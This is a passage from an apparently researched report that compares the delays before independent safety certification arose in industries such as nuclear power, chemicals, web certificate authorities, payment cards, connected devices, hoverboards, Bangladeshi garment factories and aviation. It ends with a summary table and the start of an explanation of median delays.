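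On a stricter definition, a body run by the firms it inspects isn't independent, however tough it is. INPO would then not count as a working independent body even after 47 years. Nuclear power would still have one, because the NRC was licensing and inspecting plants before 1979. On this reading, the accident happened despite an outside check, and INPO was an additional layer of oversight.

Outside certification of chemical plants began about 20 years after Bhopal, and the deadline for all members to complete their audits came 23 years after it. This private certification may still not count as working, since a company that loses its membership can go on making chemicals. If it does not count, the industry has gone 42 years since Bhopal without working certification, and longer if one counts from earlier chemical disasters.

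### Why the utilities moved faster

The chemical industry wrote principles quickly but took two decades to agree to let outsiders check whether firms followed them, partly because it had so many firms. Two dozen chief executives can meet in one room and remember which of them received the worst grade, but the chemical association had about 180 member firms, and many more stayed outside it. Chemical companies also competed with one another, whereas regulation shielded utilities from much competition and made it easier for them to share what they knew.

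Officials told Rees that before Three Mile Island each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself", even though there were few of them. The accident gave the utilities a reason to care about each other's plants.

A strong regulator also helped. King and Lenox borrow Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", which could punish a utility that INPO could not persuade. INPO's chief executives had no comparable power to close a plant. The watchdog group POGO doubted that the NRC was so formidable. According to its report *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), the NRC had closed more than half of 62 high-priority safety issues since 1984 without requiring any changes. But an agency that gives way on many routine matters may still frighten utilities enough if it occasionally shuts a plant, as the NRC did with Peach Bottom in 1987.

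The biggest difference was probably that one firm's accident could do more harm to other firms in the nuclear industry than in the chemical industry. After Three Mile Island, the NRC kept even the site's undamaged reactor closed, and another meltdown could have led to closures across the country. Rees's title, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared fate. Chemical firms shared a reputation, since polls found most people did not distinguish between them, but Bhopal did not put every chemical plant at risk of closure. A bad reputation, which AI companies could also come to share, is easier to live with than a shutdown, and a trade association can try to repair it through publicity without making any plant safer.

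WANO is a rough test of these explanations. Its founders had a shared fate, but they were numerous, spread across 31 countries and had no common regulator. They took longer to organize than the American utilities, but much less time than the chemical companies took to accept outside audits. That fits the idea that shared fate mattered most, and that small numbers and a strong regulator made the American response even faster. But the Cold War may also have slowed WANO down, and its founders already had INPO to copy.

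## Internet security

Certificate authorities, the firms that vouch for websites, depend on one another even more than nuclear utilities do, because an attacker who breaks into one can pose as almost any website. Browser makers brought these firms under an effective outside check about seven years after a 2011 break-in exposed some 300,000 people to eavesdropping. Card companies took about nine years to do the same for shops that handle card numbers. Household devices such as cameras and routers still have no such check, ten years after criminals used them to take large websites offline.

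### How a browser decides to trust a website

Someone who types in a bank's web address needs to know that the computer that answers belongs to the bank. Otherwise, an attacker who controls part of the network, such as a café's wireless router, could pose as the bank and collect passwords.

To prove its identity, the bank's site sends the browser a certificate, a small file containing the site's name and public key. The public key is a long number that lets the browser set up an encrypted connection with whoever holds the matching secret key. A company called a certificate authority has signed the file with a digital signature that anyone can check but only the authority can produce.

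The browser checks that the name in the certificate matches the address, that the certificate has not expired and that the signature is valid. It also checks that the signature leads back to an authority on a list that comes with the browser or the operating system. If a check fails, the browser shows a warning instead of the page.

The authority's main task is to make sure that whoever asks for a certificate controls the website, for example by having them put a particular file on the site.

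A browser normally accepts a certificate for any site from any authority it trusts. A bank therefore gains little by choosing a careful authority if an attacker can get a certificate in the bank's name from a careless one. Suppose a browser trusts 100 authorities, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a serious break-in in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one break-in that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

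### The audits DigiNotar passed

Outside checks on certificate authorities began well before the first disaster. In 2000, American and Canadian accountancy bodies published criteria for auditing these authorities. Browser makers later required the authorities on their trusted lists to undergo regular audits against these criteria or similar European ones. Each authority chose and paid its own auditor.

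In March 2011 an intruder obtained nine certificates for well-known websites through a business partner of Comodo, one of the larger certificate authorities. Comodo noticed quickly, cancelled the certificates and told the browser makers, who kept Comodo on their lists of trusted authorities.

A worse break-in followed that summer at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority that served ordinary websites and the Dutch government. DigiNotar had passed its audits. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report of the security firm Fox-IT's investigation, traced the first intrusion to 17 June. The intruder reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July and produced the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July, cancelled the false certificates it knew about and hired a security company. By the end of the month it thought it had contained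 the problem.

It had overlooked a certificate for Google's sites. Somebody used that certificate to intercept traffic meant for Google from 298,140 internet addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran. The number of people affected is less certain, since an office can share one address and one person can use several.

The public found out on 28 August, when the certificate's contents appeared online. Chrome had warned a user in Iran because Google had given the browser a short list of the authorities it used for its own sites. Few other websites had that protection.

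*Analysis of ‘Operation Black Tulip’*, by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes two months of eavesdropping with false certificates. The actual period was slightly shorter, because the first false certificate appeared only seven weeks before the public learned of the attack.

DigiNotar lacked basic security controls, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security*. It kept its certificate servers in a physically secure room, but the firewall that should have separated them from the rest of its network had many exceptions. An intruder took control of all eight servers. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that DigiNotar generally stored the servers' logs on the servers themselves, where the intruder had tampered with them. The company also had almost no records of when its staff had activated the keys that sign certificates.

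An auditor can confirm in a minute that a door locks, but finding out whether an outsider can get past the firewall takes much longer and requires someone to try. Even a thorough audit describes a company only as it was when the auditors visited, and DigiNotar's intruder went from the first break-in to a false certificate in less than a month.

The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not say whether there were more. The intruder might also have made certificates that looked almost identical to genuine ones, so nobody could rely on anything the affected servers had issued. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft, Mozilla and Google had removed DigiNotar from all their products. The company went bankrupt in September.

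### What public logs added

When DigiNotar failed, certificate authorities and browser makers were already drafting common minimum rules for issuing certificates. These baseline requirements took effect in July 2012. They gave auditors a more demanding standard, but an intruder who controls an authority's servers can ignore them.

Google engineers proposed that certificate authorities enter their certificates in public logs, and published a specification in June 2013. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a copy to logs that Google and other organizations run. Each log returns a signed and dated receipt, which the authority attaches to the certificate. A browser that enforces the system rejects any certificate without enough receipts. Anyone can search the logs, and a company can set up alerts for new certificates logged for its website.

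Operators can add entries to a log but can't secretly remove them. Software calculates a short digital fingerprint of the whole log, and changing even one old entry would change that fingerprint. Anyone who had kept an earlier fingerprint could then prove that somebody had altered the log.

With this system in place, browsers would have rejected any certificate the DigiNotar intruder did not log, and Google could have spotted a logged one within a day or so. DigiNotar's missing records would also have mattered less, because computers outside the company would have held copies of every usable certificate.

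Logging makes a false certificate visible but doesn't stop an authority from issuing it, so someone has to check the logs to catch it. Google watches for certificates issued in its own name, but a small charity probably doesn't.

For several years, authorities could leave most certificates out of the logs. Then Chrome began to require logging for all certificates issued after 30 April 2018. Apple introduced a similar rule that October, and Mozilla's Firefox followed in 2025.

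### Removing Symantec and Entrust

In 2015 Google found, through the certificate logs, a certificate for its own website that it had never requested. Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it during internal testing. Symantec's first count of such test certificates was far too low, and in early 2017 an outside researcher used the logs to find more improperly issued certificates.

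Google and Mozilla decided to remove Symantec, but they could not do it in a few days as they had with DigiNotar, because visitors to the many websites using Symantec's certificates would have seen warnings. Chrome stopped accepting the older certificates in April 2018 and the rest in October, which gave websites time to replace them. Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, in 2017.

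In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, because the company had repeatedly broken the rules and failed to keep its promises to improve. The case involved no break-in and no known victim. Certificates issued before a cut-off date in November remained trusted until they expired, so the decision caused much less disruption than Symantec's removal.

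Browser makers made all these decisions, and auditors supplied only some of the evidence. An unfavourable audit would do little more than embarrass a certificate authority if browsers kept accepting its certificates. The browser makers aren't entirely disinterested, since Google also runs a certificate authority, but none of the authorities they removed had any control over them.

The best working date for website certificates is 2018, when logging became unavoidable for almost every authority. The first documented serious harm was the DigiNotar attack of 2011, so the working delay is seven years. If written rules and the threat of removal were enough, the date would be 2012 and the delay one year. However, Symantec's test certificates suggest that audits against the new rules still missed a lot.

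The founding delay is harder to define because audits began 11 years before the disaster. The logs were the main new institution, and their specification appeared 21 months after the public learned of DigiNotar.

### Payment cards

Thieves who steal card numbers stored by a shop can spend the customers' money elsewhere. The Register (2000) reported in November that Visa USA planned to check the security of merchants' websites by May 2001. Nobody had yet decided whether Visa or the merchants would pay for the tests. Merchants had some reason to cooperate, because they bore most of the losses from online fraud.

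Visa and Mastercard both began security programmes in 2001, according to the handbook *PCI DSS*. The payment company Worldpay dates the announcement of Visa's programme to 1999 and adds that American Express and Discover soon set up their own. A shop that accepted several brands of card then had to satisfy several sets of rules.

By 2004 Visa and Mastercard had agreed on the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which covers matters such as encryption, passwords and software updates. Five card companies then founded the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain it, as they announced in the council's *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006).

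The council writes the standard and approves the assessors who check shops, but doesn't certify shops itself, so it is closer to an accreditation body. Each card company kept its own enforcement programme. Less than two weeks after the launch, ATM Marketplace's *PCI security council draws fire* (2006) reported Gartner analyst Avivah Litan's complaint that the five companies would still enforce the rules differently.

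### Who makes shops comply

No federal regulator enforces the standard. The card companies can fine a shop that breaks the rules or stop it from taking their cards, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (2010), the record of a March 2009 hearing. A large shop that could no longer take Visa would lose much of its business. Visa also offered $20 million in incentive payments to speed up compliance.

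Large merchants had to pass a yearly check by an approved assessor, while smaller ones could assess themselves. Compliance could cost the largest merchants up to $18 million a year.

By the time of the hearing, about 90 per cent of large American merchants had shown that they complied. Visa's incentive programme had covered merchants responsible for more than two-thirds of its annual transactions. If these were roughly the same merchants, and those that had not yet complied were of typical size, certified merchants handled at least 60 per cent of Visa's American transactions (0.9 × 0.67).

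Every business that stores, processes or transmits Visa card data must still comply with the standard, according to Visa's *Account information security program and PCI Protect cardholder data*.

### Are certified shops safer?

Robert Russo, who ran the council, told the hearing that it had never found a firm to be fully compliant at the time of a breach. Visa's Joseph Majka said much the same. This is weaker evidence for the standard than it seems, because investigators look hard for gaps after a breach, and the standard has more than 220 detailed requirements. Firms that have not been breached rarely face such a search, and many might also fail it.

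Hannaford, an American grocery chain, learned on 27 February 2008 that thieves were using card numbers stolen from its network. It received its certificate the next day. Visa removed Heartland and RBS WorldPay, two companies that processed card payments for shops, from its list of compliant firms after they too suffered break-ins, but it did not penalize shops that kept using them.

Russo explained that a firm can pass its assessment and stop complying almost immediately, for instance by delaying a software update. That may well be true, but it is a serious limitation of an annual certificate. The committee's chairman, Bennie Thompson, complained that companies could "check boxes, but not necessarily be secure".

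Measuring the benefit would require comparing break-ins at certified and uncertified firms of similar size and type. Majka instead told the committee that compliance had probably prevented many breaches. He may have been right, since encrypting card numbers and deleting unneeded ones ought to help, but his testimony doesn't show how much compliance helped.

Some of the card companies' rules made shops less safe. Michael Jones, the technology chief of the craft chain Michaels, said that shops had to keep card numbers because banks demanded them whenever a customer disputed a charge. His company had been asking for three years to send encrypted card data to its bank, and the bank still could not accept it. Shops could not change these rules because the card companies and banks controlled the council.

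Improving payment cards may reduce fraud more than improving security in shops. British banks began moving to cards with chips in 2004, and by 2007 losses on transactions had fallen from £219 million to £73 million. But counterfeit fraud against British customers rose 46 per cent between 2006 and 2007, because criminals could still use copied cards in countries without chip readers.

No single disaster prompted the certification scheme for payment cards, so the founding delay has no firm starting point. Counting from the fraud of 2000, Visa's programme started after one year and the council was founded after six. The council was more a merger of existing schemes than the start of outside checking. Certification was working by 2009 at the latest, when certified firms appear to have handled most transactions and refusal had real consequences. The working delay is therefore about nine years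 from the 2000 fraud, or longer if one counts earlier thefts.

### Connected devices after Mirai

In 2016 a malicious program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of internet-connected cameras, routers and video recorders. It got into many of them because they still had their factory passwords. Criminals used the devices to flood websites with traffic, and on 21 October an attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach.

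The owner of a hijacked camera might not notice, because it could keep filming while it attacked someone else's website. Buyers therefore had little reason to pay extra for a secure camera, and makers had little reason to build one. Nobody between the maker and the buyer could demand an outside check the way a payment card company could.

Governments and standards bodies began with advice. Britain published a code of practice in 2018, and the European standards body ETSI followed in 2020 with a standard under which makers should not give every device the same password. Finland and Singapore opened voluntary labelling schemes in 2019 and 2020. Britain made a few of the requirements compulsory in 2024, including the one on passwords, but it lets makers declare their own compliance.

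The United States chose a label backed by outside tests. The Biden administration announced the Cyber Trust Mark in July 2023, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, approved the plan in March 2024. Participation is voluntary, but manufacturers that join must follow the rules in the FCC's *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024). The FCC supervises private label administrators, one of which leads the programme and develops the standards and test methods.

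The first lead administrator was UL Solutions, which grew out of Merrill's electrical laboratory. The FCC paused the programme in June 2025 because UL Solutions had a joint venture with a Chinese firm and test sites in China (Neenan, 2026). UL Solutions withdrew in December, four months after another administrator, CTIA Certification, left.

In April 2026 the FCC appointed the ioXt Alliance as the new leader of its Cyber Trust Mark labeling program. According to *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, officials had yet to settle the security requirements, the test methods or the public register of approved products at the end of October, though the FCC commissioner in charge, Olivia Trusty, wanted labels on products in 2027.

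The FCC was also still asking how the label should look, how makers should renew their certification and what should happen to labelled products that break the rules, according to Geller (2026), in *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*. It planned to publish those questions formally on 23 November and allow 30 days for comments.

The FCC expects the mark to attract customers, but manufacturers have reason to hesitate because the FCC declined to protect manufacturers that use it from lawsuits. A company that puts the mark on a camera makes a public claim about the camera's security, and customers could sue over that claim if somebody hacks the camera.

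The federal government could create demand by buying only secure devices, but many agencies don't know which devices they already have. *Internet of Things* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that only 7 of 22 agencies fully met the requirements for listing their networked devices. The lists were due in September 2024. The harm has also continued, and in July 2026 attackers disrupted water services by changing the passwords on networked industrial controllers.

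### An open case

The European Union has gone further than the United States. Its Cyber Resilience Act, passed in 2024, makes security compulsory for most products with digital components, and its main duties apply from December 2027. Authorities will be able to fine makers and take unsafe products off the market.

The delay for connected devices has therefore not ended as of December 2026. The working figure is more than ten years, counted from the Mirai attacks of 2016. It would be longer if counted from 2012, when strangers posted live video from hundreds of people's home cameras online.

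The delay varied by country. Finland introduced its security label for connected devices three years after the Mirai botnet attacks of 2016. The American labelling rules took effect in August 2024, nearly eight years after Mirai was used to attack the internet infrastructure company Dyn. By late 2026, the American scheme had administrators and a logo, but no products carried the label.

Even the European law may not end the wait for independent certification. It will let makers of most ordinary products assess their own compliance and require an outside assessor only for some riskier types. A smart lamp sold in 2028 could meet every legal requirement even if no one outside the company had tested it.

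## Hoverboards and Bangladeshi garment factories

Outside checking has sometimes started within weeks or months. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began testing hoverboards for fire safety in February 2016. The US regulator's first count of hoverboard fires covered a period that began about two months earlier. Clothing brands and unions signed a binding agreement on factory inspections three weeks after the Rana Plaza building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013. Repairing the factories has taken far longer and is still not finished.

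### The hoverboard fires

A hoverboard is a two-wheeled electric board that the rider steers by shifting their weight. It runs on a rechargeable lithium-ion battery, like those in phones and laptops. Hoverboards were among the most popular products of the 2015 American holiday season, but some caught fire while charging and others while being ridden.

On 15 December, Elliot Kaye (2015), then chairman of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), warned in *Statement from the U.S. CPSC Chairman Elliot F. Kaye* that hoverboards had no safety standard and advised shoppers to look for a testing laboratory's mark. Five weeks later, in *Statement from U.S. CPSC Chairman Elliot F. Kaye*, Kaye (2016) told them not to rely on the mark of one such laboratory, UL. UL had certified some batteries and power supplies but no complete hoverboard, so a UL mark on a hoverboard was "at best misleading"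 and possibly counterfeit.

By mid-December the CPSC knew of 16 fires in 12 states. The count reached 52 fires in 24 states by 17 February, with more than $2 million in damage, including two homes and a car.

Retailers began withdrawing hoverboards before there was a standard to enforce. PYMNTS's *Amazon Trying Hard To Buy Back Exploding Hoverboards* reported that Amazon suspended sales in December, but Digital Trends' *Amazon will refund your hoverboard purchase, according to CPSC* reported that a few brands stayed on sale. Target and Overstock also withdrew hoverboards, and more than 60 airlines banned them. Manufacturers that wanted their customers back now had a strong reason to seek certification.

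On 2 February 2016 UL (2016) announced that it was accepting hoverboards for certification under a new set of requirements, UL 2272. Sixteen days later Howell (2016), the CPSC's acting head of compliance, wrote to manufacturers, importers and retailers. Although UL 2272 was still officially voluntary, he warned that his staff would consider any hoverboard that did not meet it defective, and might seize it at the border or seek a recall.

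The first model to pass was Ninebot's N3M320, as UL (2016) announced on 10 May. In July, ten companies recalled more than 500,000 hoverboards.

### Why UL could write the test so quickly

UL already tested battery cells, battery packs and chargers separately, but had no test of how they behaved together. A sound battery can still overheat if the charger does not suit it or the circuit board fails to cut off the current.

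UL (2016) describes the tests in a white paper. Engineers create a single fault in the battery's protection circuit and then overcharge the battery, which must not explode, catch fire or rupture. They run similar tests with a short circuit and with excessive discharge. They also drop the board three times onto concrete from about a metre, crush it, shake it, splash it, and expose it to rapid temperature changes. If the board still works after a test, they usually charge and discharge it again.

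Kaye expected hoverboards to have the same protection against overheating that properly made laptop and phone batteries already had. UL saved time by starting with an "outline of investigation", which it could use before a technical panel approved a full standard. The panel voted to publish the full standard in November 2016, more than nine months after testing began.

The fires continued after that, and Kaye (2018) reported 283 incidents of fire or overheating between December 2015 and early February 2018. Subtracting the first 52 leaves 231 in almost two years, or about 10 a month, compared with 20 a month at the start. This drop is a rough sign of improvement. The later figure includes overheating, which makes the drop look smaller than it was, but the number of hoverboards in use may also have changed. Many untested boards were still in people's homes, and CPSC guidance warned that even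 a compliant board could catch fire.

UL began accepting hoverboards for certification 63 days after 1 December 2015, the start of the regulator's count. This was a new service from an established laboratory, so strictly there was no founding delay. The best working date is July 2016, when the recall showed that selling untested boards had serious consequences. The working delay was therefore about seven months, although nobody has published the certified share of sales. In December 2022 the CPSC was still urging more than 2,000 makers and importers of hoverboards, scooters and electric bicycles to follow the relevant standards. The delay would be much longer if counted from the earlier laptop battery fires, from which engineers had already learned much of what they needed to know.

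### A draft that needed four buyers

The Bangladeshi agreement also drew on earlier work. The Spectrum garment factory collapsed in April 2005, and in February 2010 a fire at the Garib & Garib sweater factory killed 21 workers. Some brands said they had noticed dangers at Garib & Garib and stopped ordering from it, but they had not told other buyers or the authorities. Company auditors and commercial auditing firms had also approved factories where workers later died.

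Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network's *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013) traces the negotiations that followed. Both organisations took part in the talks and strongly favoured a binding agreement. In April 2010 labour groups published a list of demands that included expert inspections and public reports. Another fire killed 29 workers that December, and in April 2011 the negotiators had a draft memorandum. Gap helped to write later versions but refused to sign.

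PVH, which owns Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, signed an agreement in March 2012, and the German retailer Tchibo signed a similar one in September. The programme would start only when four major buyers had joined. On 24 November a fire at the Tazreen factory killed more than 112 people, yet no other company signed in the next five months.

Rana Plaza collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing more than 1,100 workers who had gone back into the building after its initial closure. Brands, unions and labour groups met in Geneva on 29 April, as already arranged, and agreed to draft a joint text. When those talks stalled, the unions issued a revised version of the 2012 agreement on 5 May and gave companies until 15 May to endorse it. H&M, the largest buyer of Bangladeshi clothes, announced on 13 May that it would sign, and almost forty companies followed within days.

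### What the brands promised

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) was a five-year contract between brands and unions. Three union representatives and three company representatives ran it, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. They appointed a safety inspector who could not work for a brand, union or factory, and they could not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports. The inspector had to publish each report within six weeks.

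The brands paid for the inspections according to how much they bought in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. Factories therefore neither chose nor paid their inspectors, but the brands had their own interest in cheap clothes and on-time deliveries.

Each brand had to make its suppliers accept inspections and carry out repairs by a deadline. A factory that refused would get a warning and then lose the brand's business. In return, brands had to agree on prices that made the repairs affordable, or help in another way, such as with a loan. They also promised to keep up their orders from their main suppliers for two years if this remained commercially viable. A union could take a brand that broke its promises to binding arbitration and enforce the result in the courts of the brand's home country.

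Inspections began in December 2013. By the end of September 2014, inspectors had visited 1,106 factories and found more than 80,000 safety problems, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord completes inspections in 1,106 factories* (2014). Every factory had safety problems, with an average of about 72 each.

### Liberty Fashion loses its customers

*Liberty Fashion Wears Limited Vs. Bangladesh Accord Foundation & ors* (Hakim, 2019), a High Court judgment from September 2016, recounts how one supplier lost its customers. After Rana Plaza, the British supermarket Tesco sent consulting engineers to Liberty Fashion, which employed about 5,000 people. The engineers reported that the floors of one building could barely support their own weight. Two British engineering firms agreed with the calculations. But engineers from the Bangladesh Garment Manufacturers and Exporters Association (BGMEA),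 which represents factory owners, called the building safe. A leading Bangladeshi university said the factory could use it cautiously, with minor strengthening.

On 14 October 2013 the Accord listed the factory as non-compliant on its website. Every buyer cancelled its orders. American companies in a separate inspection programme, the Alliance, stayed away too, because the two programmes had an unwritten understanding that they would accept each other's findings.

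The Accord had relied on Tesco's engineers and never sent its own inspector, although its rules required at least one visit. It argued that a visit would be pointless until the factory made repairs. The court ordered the Accord to inspect the factory and publish the result, but did not decide whether the building was safe. The missing inspection mattered because so few buyers were outside the two programmes that an unsafe verdict could ruin a factory even if it was wrong.

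### The Accord has to leave

A lawsuit by a second supplier, the Chattogram manufacturer Smart Jeans, nearly ended the programme. Smart Jeans sued after Accord brands stopped doing business with it. In August 2018 the High Court told the Accord to leave Bangladesh by 30 November and told the government not to extend its stay, according to The Financial Express' *HC asks Stitching BD Accord to leave country by Nov 30* (2018).

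The Accord appealed, and the courts repeatedly postponed its departure. In May 2019 the Accord reached a deal with the BGMEA. The Supreme Court then allowed it to stay for 281 days from 8 May, according to *SC extends tenure of Accord for 281 days* (The Independent, Bangladesh, 2019).

In *The Bangladesh Accord continues to operate* (2019), four labour groups that had witnessed the original agreement said they feared the deal would weaken worker safety. On 1 June 2020 a new Bangladeshi body, the Ready-Made Garments Sustainability Council (RSC), took over the Accord's local staff and inspections. Factory owners now govern the inspections along with brands and unions. No single factory controls the council, but owners as a group have more influence than in 2013.

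The brands' legal commitments continued after the change. They signed new agreements in 2018, 2021 and 2023, and the number of signatories had reached a record 300 by September 2026, according to Lawler's *300 apparel brands and retails sign the International Accord* (2026).

### Years of repairs

According to the Bangladesh Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2016), inspectors had confirmed repairs for only 28.8 per cent of 95,293 findings by 30 November 2015, two and a half years after the Accord was signed. Factories said they had fixed another 20.8 per cent, but about a fifth of such claims failed when inspectors checked them. Of the factories covered, 1,182 had missed at least one deadline.

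| Date | Factories that had finished their initial repairs |
|---|---|
| November 2015 | 2 |
| Late 2017 | 107 |
| Early 2020 | 273 |
| June 2025 | 746, including repairs awaiting verification |

Some of the delay was unavoidable. A detailed study of a weak building took about 45 days and usually needed two or three rounds of review before work could start. Bangladesh had few structural engineers with the right experience, and laboratories that tested concrete had long queues.

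The threat of losing customers was also hard to use against so many factories at once. By November 2015 the Accord had sent warning letters to 209 factories, but brands had ended business with only seven under its rules. Dropping all 1,182 late factories would have cut off much of the brands' supply and put huge numbers of people out of work. Browser makers faced a similar problem with Symantec, which they couldn't remove overnight because it had too many customers.

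By May 2019 the Accord put overall repairs at more than 92 per cent. The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) gives a lower figure, 81 per cent verified, for 30 June 2026. The council changed its method of calculation, and the total now includes 60,413 problems found on later visits, so the lower figure doesn't mean that factories have become more dangerous. Still, factories had yet to report repairs for nearly 19,000 of the 156,325 findings (12 per cent). Inspectors had found critical defects in 641 of the 3,128 boilers they examined. They had confirmed repairs to about half of the 641, and the rest were out of use.

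### Three weeks or nine years

The unions signed the Accord on 15 May 2013, 21 days after Rana Plaza. The foundation that ran it became a legal entity only in October, according to WBCSD's *Bangladesh Accord on Fire and Building Safety*, so the founding delay is about six months. The best date for when the Accord began working is 2014, because the first round of inspections ended that year and brands could already enforce a refusal. The working delay is nine years if counted from the Spectrum collapse of 2005, and longer if counted from earlier factory deaths. These figures apply only to factories that supplied the brands in the agreement.

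Engineers already knew how to protect a battery and how to calculate the load a concrete floor could bear, so neither case required much new science. Most of the delay in both cases came from organizing and enforcing safety checks. A technology whose failures nobody can yet predict or reproduce would also need time for research into how it fails.

The checks also suited the companies that imposed them. Amazon could stop selling one popular toy without much damage to its business, and clothing brands were demanding repairs to buildings they did not own. A firm asked to accept an expensive check on its own main product would have more reason to resist.

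When the Tazreen factory burned in November 2012, the hazard was well understood and a draft was finished, but the brands still held back. Rana Plaza killed about ten times as many people, and the brands met with the unions five days later. The 2013 deadline and H&M's early decision probably helped too, but we can't tell from a single success which of these factors was decisive.

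## The delays compared

Across eleven industries, the median founding delay is 21 months and the median working delay is between 10 and 20 years. Using other defensible dates barely changes the founding median, but it can lower the working median to 8 years or raise it to 37. Both medians come from a small number of cases, most of them American, and many are well known only because they led to a famous certification body.

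### Aviation

The first person to die in an aeroplane crash was Thomas Selfridge, an American army lieutenant, in September 1908. No single disaster prompted the Air Commerce Act of May 1926. According to the FAA, industry leaders asked for it because they thought aircraft would not sell without federal safety standards. The Act's rules took effect on 31 December 1926, and a new Aeronautics Branch approved its first aircraft design the following March, according to the FAA's *The First Federal Aviation Regulator*. *Rules of the road* (Parks, 2015) reports that by the end of 1927 the Branch had licensed 681 aircraft and given another 908 only an identification number, while 2,218 applications were still waiting. Fewer than one in five of these aircraft had a licence. Approved designs rose from 9 in June 1927 to 47 a year later, so 1928 is a reasonable working date for broad coverage, though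 partly a guess.

On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Nearly 26 months later, on 23 August 1958, the President signed the act creating the Federal Aviation Agency, which regulates American aviation today. Aircraft already needed federal certificates by then, so this case has a founding delay but no new working delay.

A body that has passed the four tests can later fail one. The FAA may delegate checks to a manufacturer's employees, and in 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before the aircraft's approval, Boeing had 79 of 91 tasks. These figures come from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after two crashes killed 346 people. In a Boeing survey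 from November 2016, 39 per cent of the employees who did this work reported undue pressure.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that the arrangement did not ensure their independence. An outside panel argued against dismantling delegation, according to FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. Aviation keeps its 1928 date here because the working date is the first year in which a body passes. On a strict reading, though, aviation's body had stopped passing the independence test by 2016.

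### Every case in one table

Each industry appears once in the first eleven rows below. Where an industry has several episodes, its row uses the one that covered the largest part of the industry, and the other seven episodes are at the end. "Industry-owned" means the inspected firms jointly run the scheme, and a dash means no usable date exists.

| Case | First harm | Trigger disaster | Founding date | Working date | Founding delay | Working delay | Type of body |
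|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | 1816 | Moselle, 1838 | 1852 | 1853 | 14 years | 37 years | Public |
| Electrical equipment | 1881 | None (mill fires, 1881) | 1894 | 1906 | 13 years | 25 years | Private |
| New medicines, safety | 1901 or earlier | Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | 1938 | 1938 | 8 months | At least 37 years | Public |
| Aviation | 1908 | Grand Canyon, 1956 | 1926, again 1958 | 1928 | 26 months (to 1958) | 20 years | Public |
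| US nuclear plants | 1979 | Three Mile Island, 1979 | 1979 | 1988 | 9 months | 9 years | Industry-owned |
| US chemical plants | 1984 or earlier | Bhopal, 1984 | 2005 | None yet | 20 years | Over 42 years | Industry-owned, outside auditors |
| Payment cards | 2000 | None (fraud, 2000) | 2001 | 2009 | 1 year | 9 years | Private |
| Garment factories | 2005 | Rana Plaza, 2013 | 2013 | 2014 | 6 months | 9 years | Private, with unions |
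| Website certificates | 2011 | DigiNotar, 2011 | 2013 | 2018 | 21 months | 7 years | Private |
| Hoverboards | 2015 | Fires, December 2015 | 2016 | 2016 | 2 months | 7 months | Private |
| Connected devices, US | 2016 | Mirai, 2016 | 2024 | None yet | Nearly 8 years | Over 10 years | Public, private laboratories |
| *Further episodes* | | | | | | | |
| US factory boilers | Before 1854 | Hartford, 1854 | 1866 | 1907 (Massachusetts) | 12 years | Over 53 years | Private, then public |
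| German factory boilers | – | Mannheim, 1865 | 1866 | – | 1 year | – | Industry-owned |
| Vaccines and antitoxins | 1901 | St. Louis, 1901 | 1902 | 1903 | 8 months | 2 years | Public |
| Medicines, effectiveness | – | Thalidomide, 1961 | 1962 | – | 10 months | – | Public |
| British medicines | – | Thalidomide, 1961 | 1963 | – | 18 months | – | Public |
| Nuclear plants worldwide | 1986 | Chernobyl, 1986 | 1989 | – | 3 years | – | Industry-owned |
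| Connected devices, Finland | 2016 | Mirai, 2016 | 2019 | None yet | 3 years | Over 10 years | Public |

### Medians and ranges

The eleven founding delays are 2, 6, 8, 9, 12, 21 and 26 months, then nearly 8, 13, 14 and 20 years. The median is 21 months, for website certificates. The mean is higher, about five and a half years, because a few industries were much slower. Electrical equipment and payment cards had no true trigger disaster, but the median is still 21 months without them. Counting all eighteen episodes lowers the median slightly, to between 18 and 21 months.

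The working delay has ended in nine of the eleven industries. It ranged from 7 months to 37 years, with a median of 9 years. That median is too low because it leaves out chemical plants and connected devices, where the delay is still running. In one of those two industries, it has already lasted more than 37 years.

With the open cases included, the median wait for the eleven industries is between 10 and 20 years, however those cases turn out. The median is the sixth-shortest wait, and five industries finished within nine years. The sixth must therefore be either connected devices, which have already passed ten years, or aviation, which took 20.

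### Open cases

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They usually use the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which counts each patient for as long as they were followed. Here, an open case counts as "still waiting" for the time elapsed so far, then leaves the calculation without counting as finished.

At each length of time when one or more waits ended, the estimate multiplies the previous share by the fraction that went on waiting:

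new share = old share × (1 − number that ended ÷ number still waiting just before)

For the eleven industries, the steps are:

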